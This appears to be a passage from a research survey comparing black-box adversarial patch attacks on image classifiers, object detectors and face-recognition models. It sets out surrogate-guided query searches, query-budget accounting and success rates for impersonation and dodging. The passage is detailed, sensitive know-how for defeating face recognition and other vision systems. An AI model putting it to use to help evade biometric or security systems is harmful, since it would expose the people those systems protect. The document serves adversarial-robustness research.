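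It is less clear what a more recent attack searches. In *SAP-DIFF*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to make a face-mask patch for impersonation. They describe the attack as query-based and assume that the victim model returns its embedding, the list of numbers it uses to compare faces. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, they report 93% to 98% success with averages of 25 to 47 queries.

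However, their algorithm computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the diffusion model's latent array, and one term of that loss depends on the output of the face model under attack. A victim that returns only embeddings doesn't provide this gradient, and the algorithm has no step to estimate it. Estimating it from 25 queries would be very hard because the latent array has thousands of numbers. If the researchers computed it directly, they needed the victim's parameters, which makes the attack white-box.

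*SAP-DIFF*'s comparison with the small-space search is also unreliable. For Labeled Faces in the Wild, it lists the same percentages and query counts that Wei and colleagues reported for impersonation. Those results came from identifying one person among 5,752, whereas *SAP-DIFF* tests whether two photos show the same person. The paper is therefore weak evidence for using queries to search a generator.

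### When the space contains no working patch

The main objection to small-space search is that the surrogates may be unable to produce a patch that fools the victim, whatever the setting. For N pictures, the success rate can never exceed

S_max = (number of pictures for which at least one setting works) / N

however many queries the attacker sends. A search over pixels has a limit too, but it is at least as high, because every patch in the small space is also a possible result of a pixel search.

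In the face search on CosFace50, about 60% of impersonation attempts failed within the limit of 250 queries, though successful ones took 77 on average. In the 2023 work on detectors, most of the gain came in the first two steps, and success flattened as the count neared 10. For segmentation, most of the gain came in the first three or four steps, and success flattened towards 20.

The weight search can fail when the surrogates were all built for the wrong task. When all of them were segmentation models, success on a detector stayed close to zero throughout the search. With two detectors and two segmentation models as surrogates, a single altered picture succeeded 60% to 70% of the time on victims of both kinds.

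A curve that flattens doesn't prove that the space contains no better patches, because the search may be stuck. In the generator experiment, for example, random search and gradient estimation worked on the same 120 numbers, but on Tiny-YOLOv3 they left the detector's score at 68.2 and 23.2, respectively. For ensemble weights, Cai and colleagues replaced the victim's answers with the exact gradient of its loss with respect to the weights. With 4, 10 and 20 surrogates, success was about the same as it had been with the victim's answers, so better use of the queries would probably have gained little, whereas adding surrogates did raise success.

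Adding surrogates is the remedy that complicates the search least, since each new model widens the space but adds only one weight to tune. This requires suitable models, which are easier to find for ImageNet classifiers than for a specialised product. Another option is a richer space, such as TREMBA's, which has 1,568 numbers to search. That takes longer but can reach changes that four weights cannot. With four surrogates each, BASES beat TREMBA at low query counts, but TREMBA overtook it with more queries.

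Proponents of small-space search reply that the attacker can switch to a pixel search once the curve flattens. Even if the attacker uses all 250 queries before switching, that is only 13% of the 1,972 that a pixel search from a random start averaged when dodging FaceNet. The refined face patches described earlier show that switching can help, at least for impersonation. An attacker can also switch sooner, for example when several rounds pass without a better score.

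The seeded search in the ImageNet table skipped the weight search and started the pixel search from the equal-weight picture. On DenseNet-121, 75.5% of those pictures worked at once, but Square Attack succeeded on only 33.9% of the rest within 500 queries each. BASES reached 99.4% overall with at most 50 queries each. When the surrogates are this good, an attacker should tune the weights first and save the pixel search for the pictures that remain, which would be about 4% of them on VGG-19. With the three face models, 27% to 60% of impersonation attempts remain after the small-space search, so the pixel search matters much more.

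## Why a surrogate helps the search and when it misleads

A surrogate can also guide every step of a query search. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient for the current image, which takes no queries, and uses it as an estimate of the victim's gradient. Researchers disagree about how accurate this estimate is.

Suya and colleagues found no evidence that surrogate gradients would help their hybrid attacks, though they had expected them to. They attacked surrogates for MNIST and CIFAR10 and compared the surrogate's gradient with the victim's on the intermediate images. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients was close to zero, meaning they were nearly perpendicular. An earlier study had found the same on ImageNet. Suya and colleagues concluded that simply adding the gradients would not work, possibly because the gradients of deep networks are noisy. However, they reported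 no results for an attack that combined the gradients, and they left open whether a more sophisticated method could use them.

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy*, came to nearly the opposite view. Their attack, GFCS, makes faint changes to the whole picture using score feedback, and takes every direction it tries from a surrogate:

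1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's margin at the current picture.
2. Move the picture a fixed distance along that gradient and query the victim. If the victim's margin doesn't improve, try the same distance the other way.
3. If no surrogate's gradient helps, pick a surrogate at random, give each of its class scores a random weight, and try the gradient of the weighted sum. Repeat with new weights until a step helps, then return to step 1.

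With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, GFCS fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with a median of 6 queries.

### What a nearly perpendicular gradient is worth

A short calculation shows that both findings can be right. Suppose the attacker can change d numbers and measures the slope of the victim's loss along q random directions, all perpendicular to one another. Each random direction captures on average 1/d of the squared length of the victim's gradient, so together they capture q/d. A surrogate gradient with cosine c captures c² in a single direction. To match it, the attacker would need

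q = c² * d

random directions, with about one query for each. The table shows how many queries per step the surrogate replaces.

| Cosine | Angle | MNIST picture (784 numbers) | CIFAR10 picture (3,072) | 50 by 50 patch (7,500) | ImageNet picture (150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 88.9° | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 2 | 8 | 19 | 376 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 31 | 123 | 300 | 6,021 |

Suya and colleagues measured on MNIST and CIFAR10, where a cosine of 0.05 is worth 2 to 8 queries per step. On ImageNet it is worth hundreds, because a random direction there is closer to perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.002. A surrogate at 0.05 would lower the loss about 24 times as fast per query as a random direction. Neither paper reports exact cosines, so this calculation shows only that the two results are compatible.

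Suya and colleagues attacked a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 with three small LeNet models as surrogates. Lord and colleagues also did well on CIFAR-10, but their surrogate was a 20-layer version of the 110-layer victim, so its gradients were probably much closer to the victim's.

The calculation assumes that the loss is nearly linear over each step, that the victim returns exact scores, and that the attacker gives the surrogate's direction the right weight, which requires some idea of c.

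The benefit depends on how many queries the attacker already uses per step. For a small step, progress is proportional to the cosine between the estimated and true gradients, which is the square root of the captured share. With 100 random directions on the 7,500-number patch, a step makes about 11.5% as much progress as a step along the true gradient. Adding a surrogate with a cosine of 0.2 doubles this to 23%, but a cosine of 0.05 only raises it to 12.6%.

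None of these papers measures the cosine for a patch. It might be higher for a universal patch, because the gradient is averaged over many pictures and positions, which would cancel some of the noise that Suya and colleagues blame.

### P-RGF: deciding how far to trust the surrogate

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, mix the surrogate's gradient into the estimate. Their method, P-RGF, estimates the victim's gradient from random directions, as other query attacks do, but tilts each direction towards the surrogate's gradient v:

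u = sqrt(λ) * v + sqrt(1 - λ) * r

Here r is a random direction perpendicular to v, and both have length 1. If λ is 0, the attack ignores the surrogate, and if λ is 1, it uses the surrogate's gradient alone and saves the queries for the estimate. Cheng and colleagues derive the best λ from c, d and the number of queries q. The attacker should drop the surrogate if

c² ≤ 1 / (d + 2q - 2)

and use it alone if

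c² ≥ (2q - 1) / (d + 2q - 2)

With 50 queries per step on a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the attacker can use the surrogate alone if the cosine c between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's is at least 0.019. For the 7,500-number patch, c must be at least 0.114. The surrogate is no help for the patch if c is below about 0.011, and between those two values the attacker should mix the surrogate's direction with random ones. An attacker can estimate c with few queries because it is a single number. P-RGF measures the slope along the surrogate's direction v and estimates the length of the victim's gradient from ten random directions, repeating the length estimate every ten steps.

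The attack results suggest that the average cosine is high enough to be very useful, although a reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought it was too low. The table shows the average number of queries per successful untargeted attack with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. In the reduced search, the attacker draws random directions on a 50 by 50 grid and enlarges them to the full image, which leaves 7,500 numbers to search, as many as in the patch. Success rates ranged from 97.7% to 100%.

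| Victim | Full picture: no surrogate / P-RGF | Saving | Reduced search: no surrogate / P-RGF | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 / 745 | 43% | 910 / 649 | 29% |
| VGG-16 | 749 / 331 | 56% | 372 / 250 | 33% |
| ResNet-50 | 673 / 265 | 61% | 429 / 232 | 46% |

The surrogate saved less in the smaller search on all three victims, which matches the calculation. It would probably also save less in a patch search than in the whole-image attacks where researchers have tested it.

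Giving the surrogate too much weight can be worse than not using it. In the reduced search, fixing λ at 0.5 took 15% to 70% more queries than leaving the surrogate out. Too little weight also hurts. One version of Ma and colleagues' label-feedback attack gives the surrogate's direction the same weight as each random one. For an image with 3,072 values and 200 directions, they calculate that this version beats a search without a surrogate only if the cosine is between about 0.014 and 0.61. Above that range, averaging in 199 random directions weakens the surrogate's much better one. Their other version measures the slope along the surrogate's direction more precisely, which takes several queries per surrogate.

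Cheng and colleagues also found that the surrogate's gradient is most similar to the victim's at the start of an attack and becomes less useful as the attack continues. A likely reason is that the early steps use up the weaknesses the two models share. If so, an attacker who starts from a surrogate-trained patch has already gained much of what the surrogate's gradient could add.

### Where GFCS needs more than the gradient

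The median of 6 queries is partly due to large steps. GFCS moves the picture a distance of 2 per step and allows a total change of about 12.3 on VGG-16, so six steps in one direction would nearly reach the limit. Lord and colleagues cut the median of an older attack, which uses only the random class-score gradients of step 3, from 117 queries to 15 by making its steps ten times as long. They argue that earlier attacks used surrogates too cautiously.

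Large steps are also a likely reason the gradient sometimes fails. A tiny step one way or the other along the gradient would nearly always help, unless the cosine were exactly zero. Over a longer distance, the victim's loss can curve back up in both directions. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when Lord and colleagues removed step 3.

| Victim | Full GFCS, one surrogate: success / median queries | Gradient only, one surrogate | Gradient only, four surrogates |
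|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.90% / 6 | 58.55% | 98.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.85% / 4 | 75.90% | 96.50% |
| Inception-v3 | 98.60% / 18 | 38.25% | 80.20% |

With one surrogate, the gradient alone failed on 41% of pictures on VGG-16 and 62% on Inception-v3. Using four surrogates eliminated most of these failures. In targeted attacks with four surrogates, more than half of 1,000 pictures still needed step 3 at least once, so the gradient is less useful when the attacker wants a specific answer.

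Lord and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to recompute the surrogate's gradient for each picture. They collected gradients over many pictures, extracted the most common directions, and tried those as a fixed list of changes. The list did no better than simple wave patterns that involve no model, and GFCS needed far fewer queries than either. Much of the surrogate's value therefore comes from its gradient at the picture being attacked.

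### Starts, directions and spaces

A surrogate can give a search a better starting point, better directions or a smaller space to search. A poor surrogate does the least damage when it supplies the starting point, because the search can move away from a bad one. On the attack-resistant CIFAR10 model, starting points from ordinary surrogates saved hardly any queries, but they also barely changed the success rate. AutoZOOM's success rate was 65.3% with them and 64.3% without, and NES's was 38.0% with them and 38.1% without.

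A bad direction wastes queries at every step until the attacker stops using it. GFCS loses two queries when a surrogate gradient fails in both directions, and P-RGF can reduce the gradient's weight to zero. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) combines random search with biased surrogate gradients by making the random changes larger along recent gradients. It still samples other directions, so a misleading gradient slows the search but doesn't confine it to the wrong directions.

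A small space excludes everything outside it. Suppose a space with k directions contains a share s of the victim's squared gradient. A random direction inside it then captures s/k on average, compared with 1/d for a random direction over all the numbers, so the space helps if

s > k / d

However many queries the attacker sends, the estimate can't capture more than s.

The class-score gradients in step 3 of GFCS span a space of at most 1,000 dimensions on ImageNet. For a 299 by 299 pixel image, which has 268,203 numbers, searching this space helps if it contains more than 0.4% of the victim's squared gradient. For the 7,500-number patch, the threshold is 13%. GFCS can partly escape a bad space because it computes a new one after every successful step, whereas a search over ensemble weights uses the same surrogates throughout.

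### When the surrogate doesn't match the victim

The face attack by Wei and colleagues shows how much a poor search space can lower the success rate. With FaceNet as the only surrogate, dodging succeeded on 13.21% of faces against ArcFace34, compared with 72.86% with three surrogates. A single surrogate leaves no ensemble weights to tune, so the attack could use queries to adjust only the patch's position and the step size, and every pattern came from FaceNet's gradients.

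In the other direction, the best single surrogate reached 89.37% against FaceNet. Gradient cosine can't fully explain this difference, because the cosine between two models' gradients at a given picture is the same whichever model is the surrogate. The difference is probably partly because FaceNet is easier to disturb, as the GaP results suggested.

Adding a suitable surrogate to unsuitable ones doesn't always help. On CIFAR10, Suya and colleagues measured how often adversarial images made on different surrogate ensembles, without any search, fooled an ordinary model and one trained to resist attacks.

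| Surrogates | Ordinary victim | Attack-resistant victim |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary models | 65.6% | 9.4% |
| Two attack-resistant models | 18.1% | 37.8% |
| All five | 63.5% | 9.5% |

The mixed ensemble did no better against the resistant victim than the three ordinary models alone. Suya and colleagues suspect the attack concentrates on the ordinary models because their losses are easier to change. They suggest that attackers try several ensembles on the first few pictures and keep the one that transfers best. Twenty pictures per ensemble would probably be enough to distinguish a 9% transfer rate from a 38% one.

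Transformers show a similar pattern. The table gives the average size of the change that Ma and colleagues needed to fool three victims after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks with label feedback, where smaller is better. The first surrogate they list is ResNet-50, a convolutional network. For the two transformer victims, Swin and GC ViT, they add ConViT, a hybrid of convolutional and transformer designs, and three other models with transformer layers.

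| Victim | No surrogate | One surrogate | Two surrogates | Five surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Swin | 9.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| GC ViT | 7.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

A single surrogate more than halved the change needed for the convolutional victim but barely helped against Swin. Adding ConViT roughly halved the change needed for Swin. For ViT, another transformer, the change needed was 4.6 with no surrogate, 5.2 with ResNet-50 alone, and 3.6 with ResNet-50 and ConViT together. ResNet-50 had helped on ViT at 2,000 queries, so the harm appeared only later in the search. The weight search over 20 surrogates, nearly all convolutional, also did much worse on a vision transformer than on its other victims.

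Even a well-chosen pair of surrogates can mislead a targeted attack. On ViT, the average change after 10,000 queries was 17.1 with the same two surrogates and 13.9 without a surrogate. Ma and colleagues note that a direction leading to the target class in the victim may not lead there in the surrogate, so their attack has to choose a different target class for the surrogate. Their simpler version, which gives every direction equal weight, reached 12.2 with the same surrogates. Equal weighting limits the surrogates' influence, which may help when their directions are poor.

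In tests by Ma and colleagues, resistant surrogates also suited resistant victims, and combining two surrogates hardened in different ways gave the best results against defended models. GFCS needed the fewest queries on an Inception-v3 hardened by adversarial training. But that training covered only single-step gradient attacks, and its creators acknowledged that attacks with more steps still worked.

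The victims and surrogates in these tests also have fairly similar training data. The later survey by Suya and colleagues points out that attacks can become much less successful when the data overlap less. The 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues uses transformer designs from 2021 and 2023. None of these experiments attacks a model released in 2025 or 2026 or uses a patch, so the figures are a rough guide to how much mismatch would weaken a patch attack today.

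### Repairing the surrogate with the victim's answers

LeBA, the attack in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), uses the victim's answers to make the surrogate more like the victim. Each query changes a small, blurred spot of the picture. The attack uses the surrogate's gradient to set the probability of picking each pixel, and the victim's answer to choose whether to brighten or darken it. The surrogate therefore only has to identify which pixels matter. Every 20 rounds, LeBA also runs a few gradient steps on the surrogate and tests the result on the victim.

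LeBA learns from the queries it has already sent. If a query changes the picture by Δ and the victim's probability for the correct class goes from P to P', the victim's gradient g_v must roughly satisfy

g_v · Δ = log P' - log P

where the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. After every 24 stored queries, LeBA adjusts the surrogate so that its own gradient gives the same values, up to a scaling factor. It also trains the surrogate to give the same probabilities as the victim.

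The table shows average queries per successful attack on Inception-v3, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Each row adds one component to the row above.

| Attack | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel search without a surrogate | 97.8% | 874.5 |
| Surrogate chooses the pixels | 98.2% | 725.2 |
| Surrogate's gradient steps added | 99.2% | 295.7 |
| LeBA, surrogate also learns | 99.4% | 243.8 |

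Learning cut the queries by 18%, much less than adding the gradient steps did. Training on the slopes alone helped more than training on the probabilities alone (257.8 queries compared with 276.8). The repaired surrogate also reduced the average from 183.0 to 151.3 queries on 1,000 new pictures without further training, so an attacker with many pictures can reuse it across them. The gain depends on the surrogate, though. With VGG-16 in place of ResNet-152, learning left the average almost unchanged, at 337.8 compared with 336.6.

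Suya and colleagues tried a simpler fix in 2019. They saved images from the query searches, labelled them with the victim's answers, and added them to the surrogates' training data. The table shows how this changed the average number of queries per success in their seeded attacks on ordinary victim models.

| Data | Query attack | Fixed surrogates | Retrained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 282 | 194 |
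| MNIST | NES | 1,000 | 671 |
| CIFAR10 | AutoZOOM | 276 | 459 |
| CIFAR10 | NES | 340 | 427 |

Retraining the surrogates cut queries by about a third on MNIST but increased them by 26% to 66% on CIFAR10. The share of CIFAR10 seeds that worked at once also fell, from 65.6% to 19.7% with AutoZOOM and to 40.7% with NES. Suya and colleagues think the saved pictures were too similar to one another to train on, since each search produces many slight variations of a single picture. They suggest mixing in ordinary pictures or leaving some of the surrogates unchanged.

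LeBA's training pictures are as similar to one another as those of Suya and colleagues. But Suya and colleagues trained on labels, while LeBA learns from how the victim's score changes between pictures. Two nearly identical pictures usually have the same label, so the second adds little, but the difference between their scores shows the slope of the victim's score. This may be why LeBA's repair worked on ImageNet, although the two experiments also used different surrogates. A patch search with score feedback produces the same kind of data, and a universal search gives a slope for each of the thirty pictures in its batch.

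## Which strategy wins at which query budget

Many attackers have either surrogates or query access, but not both. Which is more useful depends partly on the attacker's goal. In 2022, Wei and colleagues compared GenAP, which sends no queries, with four query-only attacks on face-recognition models. The four were TPA, ZO-AdaMM (run with its patch fixed in one place), RHDE, and LO. RHDE moves an ordinary sticker around the face without changing its pattern, and LO alternates between moving the patch and changing its pixels.

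The table shows success rates. The query counts are averages per successful attack, as a range over the six tests.

| Attack | Queries | Dodging: FaceNet | Dodging: ArcFace50 | Dodging: CosFace50 | Impersonation: FaceNet | Impersonation: ArcFace50 | Impersonation: CosFace50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAP | 0 | 58.50% | 57.00% | 56.50% | 28.75% | 27.50% | 24.25% |
| RHDE | 408–586 | 48.82% | 35.39% | 42.93% | 41.63% | 29.40% | 35.64% |
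| ZO-AdaMM | 1,972–3,198 | 65.79% | 41.58% | 43.47% | 50.52% | 40.41% | 39.16% |
| LO | 1,105–2,870 | 76.82% | 61.59% | 55.14% | 55.69% | 42.67% | 38.66% |
| TPA | 1,204–3,878 | 94.54% | 65.44% | 61.43% | 68.95% | 44.00% | 35.56% |

GenAP beat ZO-AdaMM on two of the three victims for dodging, including by 15 points on ArcFace50, but ZO-AdaMM won on all three for impersonation. From dodging to impersonation, average success fell from 57% to 27% for GenAP but only from 50% to 43% for ZO-AdaMM. Wei and colleagues average the two goals in their summary, which puts ZO-AdaMM ahead by 46.82% to 42.08% and hides GenAP's lead in dodging. RHDE lost to GenAP on every victim for dodging but beat it on every victim for impersonation, although it never changes the sticker's pattern.

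The choice of query attack also matters. For dodging, TPA beat GenAP on all three victims, and LO beat it on two. TPA and LO both move the patch, so ZO-AdaMM may have lost partly because its patch stayed in one place.

The comparison with GenAP is not quite like for like. GenAP's patch covers the eyes and eyebrows, which Wei and colleagues' own attack has to avoid. Wei and colleagues give a patch size of 25 by 30 pixels and no separate size for GenAP. The test faces probably differed too, since every GenAP rate is a multiple of 0.25%, as a test on 400 faces would produce, while none of the ZO-AdaMM rates is.

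For targeted universal patches, query search beats transfer by a much wider margin. On VGG, for example, Croce and colleagues reached 70.8% with query search and 3.3% with transferred patches. The transferred patches came from a single surrogate, but Croce and colleagues note that Brown and colleagues, who trained on several models, had similarly low results for a patch of this size, about 5% of the picture. Croce and colleagues also tested universal frames, which change only a border six pixels wide. These frames cover about 10% of the picture, yet their transfer rate was 0.0% in both directions, while query search reached 55.5% on VGG and 65.3% on ResNet.

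### Three ways to count queries

Wei and colleagues average the query count over successful attacks only. Croce and colleagues average it over all pictures, and a failed attack usually counts as the full limit. If S is the success rate, m the average over successes and B the limit, then

average over all pictures = S * m + (1 - S) * B

Croce and colleagues tested one of their attacks, which changes 50 scattered pixels, with a limit of 10,000 queries. It fooled VGG on 97.4% of pictures, averaging 497 queries over the successes and 745 over all pictures. The 2.6% of attempts that failed raised the average by half, but they raised the median only from 80 to 86.

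An attacker also spends queries on failures, so the third count, queries per fooled picture, is the average over all pictures divided by S. The table gives the three counts for targeted image-specific patches on VGG, with a limit of 50,000 queries. Two of the attacks move the patch with Croce and colleagues' method but change its pixels with an existing attack, either Square Attack or SignHunter, a deterministic search method. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

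| Attack | Success | Average over all pictures | Average over successes | Queries per fooled picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 72.7% | 22,912 | about 12,700 | about 31,500 |
| With Square Attack | 70.9% | 23,749 | about 13,000 | about 33,500 |
| With SignHunter | 63.6% | 25,634 | about 11,700 | about 40,300 |
| TPA | 5.1% | 29,934 | unknown | about 587,000 |
| Estimated gradients | 23.9% | 44,134 | about 25,500 | about 184,700 |

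SignHunter has the lowest average query count over successful attacks because it fails on more of the hard images, whose queries are then left out of the average. TPA uses about three times as many queries per fooled image as estimated gradients. Its average over all images is lower only because it can stop before reaching the query limit.

Ranking attacks by median instead of average queries can also change the order. The median over all pictures is the budget at which an attack has fooled half of them, so it gives one point on the curve of success against budget. On ResNet, the SignHunter version had a lower average than the Square Attack version, 31,250 queries against 32,290. But it fooled only 48.6% of the pictures, so its median was the 50,000-query limit, higher than the Square Attack version's 40,122.

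The same correction raises the query count for Wei and colleagues' small-space search, which has a limit of 250 queries. For impersonation on CosFace50, they report 77 queries at 40.08% success. Including failed attacks, the search uses about 450 queries per fooled face. For dodging on FaceNet, the count rises only from 11 to about 20.

The paper gives no query limit for ZO-AdaMM, but the limit can't be lower than the reported average. On CosFace50 impersonation, ZO-AdaMM therefore needs at least 7,900 queries per fooled face. The small-space search still needs far fewer queries under either rule.

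### Costs that query counts leave out

The small-space search replaces queries with computation on the attacker's own computer. Each patch it sends takes 150 gradient steps on three surrogates, or 450 gradient computations. An attack that succeeds after 11 queries has used about 5,000 gradient computations, and one that reaches the query limit has used 112,500. This is a small amount of computation for someone with a graphics card, but a plot with queries on the horizontal axis leaves it out.

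Surrogates can also be hard to get. Suya and colleagues warn in their survey that good public models may not exist outside ordinary image recognition, especially in security-critical fields. An attacker can then try to copy the victim model by querying it, but this can take many queries. DiSGUIDE, a copying method the survey cites, needs at least 4 million for models trained on the small CIFAR-10 images, more than the 3 million images that one universal Patch-RS search sends.

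Some attacks labelled "transfer" also use queries. *Back in Black* includes in this category attacks that query the victim model for labels to train a surrogate. One of them uses between 1% and 100% of the victim's training data, or 500 to 50,000 labels on CIFAR-10. If each label counts as a query, this attack belongs with the hybrids rather than at a budget of zero.

### Unequal knowledge and unequal effort

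Suya and colleagues criticise papers that compare attackers with different knowledge. Their example is ODS-RGF, which takes its search directions from surrogates and makes faint changes to the whole image. In the original comparison, ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates by running it as a seeded search.

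| Attack | Surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack, seeded | four | 100% | 117 |

The seeded version used about a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. Wei and colleagues' main comparison is also uneven, because their attack uses queries as well as three surrogates, while each of the others uses surrogates or queries, but not both.

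Suya and colleagues also object to running every transfer attack for the same number of steps. In their tests of targeted attacks on a DenseNet, SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM when both ran for 100 steps. But MIDI-FGSM takes about half as long per step, and it did better when each attack had 30 minutes per batch of images. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% with enough steps. Success on the surrogates had reached 100% almost immediately, so it couldn't be used to tell whether more steps would help.

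A transfer rate measured after a short run may therefore understate what an attacker can do with no queries. This probably isn't the main reason for the 3.3% on VGG, because Croce and colleagues trained those patches for 1,000 steps, while papers on targeted attacks typically use about 40. Longer runs don't always help, since success on a model trained to resist attacks peaked after about ten steps. An attacker with only ten queries could save the patch at ten points in its training and try each version on the victim.

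Suya and colleagues also recommend harder tests, because untargeted attacks on ordinary models often succeed nearly every time, which hides the differences between attacks. The face results support this. GenAP ranked above RHDE on every victim for dodging, but the ranking reversed for impersonation, so testing only one of the two tasks would have been misleading.

### How many pictures justify a universal patch

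The one-off cost of a universal search pays off only if the attacker uses the patch on enough pictures. Let Q be the queries for the search and U the share of pictures the patch fools. An image-specific search uses q queries on average and succeeds with probability S. The universal patch is cheaper per fooled picture once the number of pictures N satisfies

N > (Q * S) / (U * q)

On VGG, Patch-RS uses 100,000 queries to make a universal patch with a 70.8% success rate. Its targeted image-specific patches take 22,912 queries per picture and succeed 72.7% of the time. The break-even point is 4.5 pictures, so the universal patch needs fewer queries per fooled picture from the fifth picture on. With five pictures, it needs about 28,200, against 31,500 for the image-specific attack. On ResNet, where the universal patch works less often, it needs fewer queries from the seventh picture on.

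These numbers count each test of a universal patch as one query. If each of the 30 pictures in the batch counts as a query instead, the break-even point moves to the 135th picture on VGG and the 182nd on ResNet.

The universal patch is also larger, with 2,500 pixels to the image-specific patch's 1,600. A larger image-specific patch would probably need fewer queries, which would move the break-even point later. On the other hand, the universal patch has to work at random positions, while the image-specific search can choose the best position.

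The target class can matter more than either. If each image-specific attack takes ResNet's average number of queries, a universal "digital clock" patch uses fewer queries in total from the second picture on. A "butcher shop" patch works on only 1.0% of pictures and needs 184 pictures to match the image-specific total, which a "colobus" patch never matches.

An attacker who needs to fool the model on one particular picture should still choose an image-specific search, however many queries it takes on average. On ResNet, the universal patch fails on about 70% of pictures, and more queries on a new picture won't help unless the attacker changes the patch.

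### Published results by budget

The next table sorts published patch results by the nearest query budget. Rows with the same letter share a paper, task and victim, so their success rates are comparable, apart from the differences already noted for GenAP. Rows without a letter have no counterpart in the table. In set A, the paired numbers are for dodging and impersonation, and the query counts are averages over successful attacks.

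| Budget | Strategy and attack | Task | Victim and year of test | Feedback | Queries | Success | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Transfer-only, GenAP | One face | FaceNet, 2022 | None | 0 | 58.50% / 28.75% | A |
| 0 | Transfer-only, GaP | Dodging, one patch per face | FaceNet, 2025 | None | 0 | 86.4% | |
| 0 | Transfer-only, PGD | Universal, targeted | VGG, 2022 | None | 0 | 3.3% | B |
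| About 10 | Small-space search | One face | FaceNet, 2022 | Scores | 11 / 27 | 96.65% / 72.83% | A |
| About 100 | Query-only, PatchBandit | Hiding the top object | Faster R-CNN, 2026 | Scores | 177 (median) | 89.7% | |
| About 1,000 | Query-only, Patch-RS | One picture, untargeted | VGG, 2022 | Scores | 429 (median) | About 50% | C |
| About 1,000 | Seeded search | One face | FaceNet, 2022 | Scores | 834 / 1,311 | 97.73% / 87.37% | A |
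| About 1,000 | Query-only, TPA | One face | FaceNet, 2022 | Scores | 1,204 / 2,389 | 94.54% / 68.95% | A |
| About 1,000 | Query-only, ZO-AdaMM | One face | FaceNet, 2022 | Scores | 1,972 / 2,874 | 65.79% / 50.52% | A |
| About 10,000 | Query-only, Patch-RS | One picture, untargeted | VGG, 2022 | Scores | 10,000 (limit) | 87.8% | C |
| About 10,000 | Query-only, Patch-RS | One picture, targeted | VGG, 2022 | Scores | 14,407 (median) | About 50% | D |
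| About 100,000 | Query-only, Patch-RS | One picture, targeted | VGG, 2022 | Scores | 50,000 (limit) | 72.7% | D |
| About 100,000 | Query-only, HardBeat | One patch per class pair, targeted | ResNet18, 2023 | Labels | 50,000 (limit) | Above 50% for 25 of 90 pairs | |
| About 100,000 | Query-only, Patch-RS | Universal, targeted | VGG, 2022 | Scores | 100,000 (limit) | 70.8% | B |

Only set A covers transfer, queries and both kinds of hybrid attack. Its success rates are measured at each attack's query limit, so the table doesn't show that the small-space search fools 96.65% of faces within 11 queries. But the average query counts give an upper bound on when that search overtakes GenAP. If successful dodging attacks took 11 queries on average, at most 11/30 of them, or 37%, can have taken 30 or more. The small-space search had therefore fooled at least 61% of faces before its thirtieth query,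 more than GenAP's 58.50%. For impersonation, the same reasoning puts it ahead of GenAP within about 50 queries.

A query-only attack needs a larger query budget to overtake a transfer-only one. RHDE averaged 522 queries for impersonation on FaceNet, which means it overtook GenAP at a budget of about 1,700 queries or less. It never overtook GenAP for dodging.

Set A covers only FaceNet, the easiest of the face models to attack. On CosFace50, the small-space search beat GenAP by only six points in dodging attacks.

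Comparing rows from different sets is riskier. HardBeat is the only attack in the table that searches using only labels, which can greatly reduce success. Suya and colleagues report that in targeted attacks that make faint changes, the best label-only method reached 20% success at 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores succeeded nearly every time. The 2025 and 2026 results don't make the table much more current, because FaceNet and Faster R-CNN both date from 2015.

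### The missing experiment

Set B has one result at zero queries and another at 100,000, but none in between and none for a hybrid attack. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Croce and colleagues ran all three types of attack (transfer-only, query-only and hybrid) on the same universal patch task. *Back in Black* covers 20 attacks published between 2019 and 2021, but it can't provide this comparison because only one of them, TPA, uses patches.

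Croce and colleagues' test of universal patches would be a good basis for the experiment. The transfer-only attacker would train on an ensemble that contains no close relative of the victim, and could hold out one surrogate to decide when to stop training. The seeded search would start from the resulting patch and continue with Patch-RS, and the query-only search would run Patch-RS from its usual random squares. The small-space search would tune the surrogates' weights, and the researchers should report its computing time as well as its query count.

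The query budget should be measured in images sent to the victim model. If each patch is tested on a batch of 30 images, 10 images are too few to test one patch, 100 are enough for three, and 100,000 are enough for about 3,300. The full Patch-RS search tests 100,000 patches, so the budgets compared have to extend to 3 million images. A surrogate would probably help most at small budgets, where a query-only search has tested few patches, but the table has no results that test this for universal patches.

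The experiment would also need many repeated runs. Over three runs, the standard deviation of Patch-RS's average success was 1.3 points on VGG and 8.0 on ResNet. With three runs per strategy, the average on ResNet would have a standard error of nearly five points, so the experiment could not detect a small advantage for the seeded search.

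## What limited query access changes for attackers and defenders

The comparisons so far assume that the attacker can query the victim model for as long as the search lasts. In practice, query limits, fees and the risk of losing an account restrict the number of queries, and some victim models return only labels. If the attacker can reach the model only through its camera, they have to print each patch they test and hold it in front of the lens.

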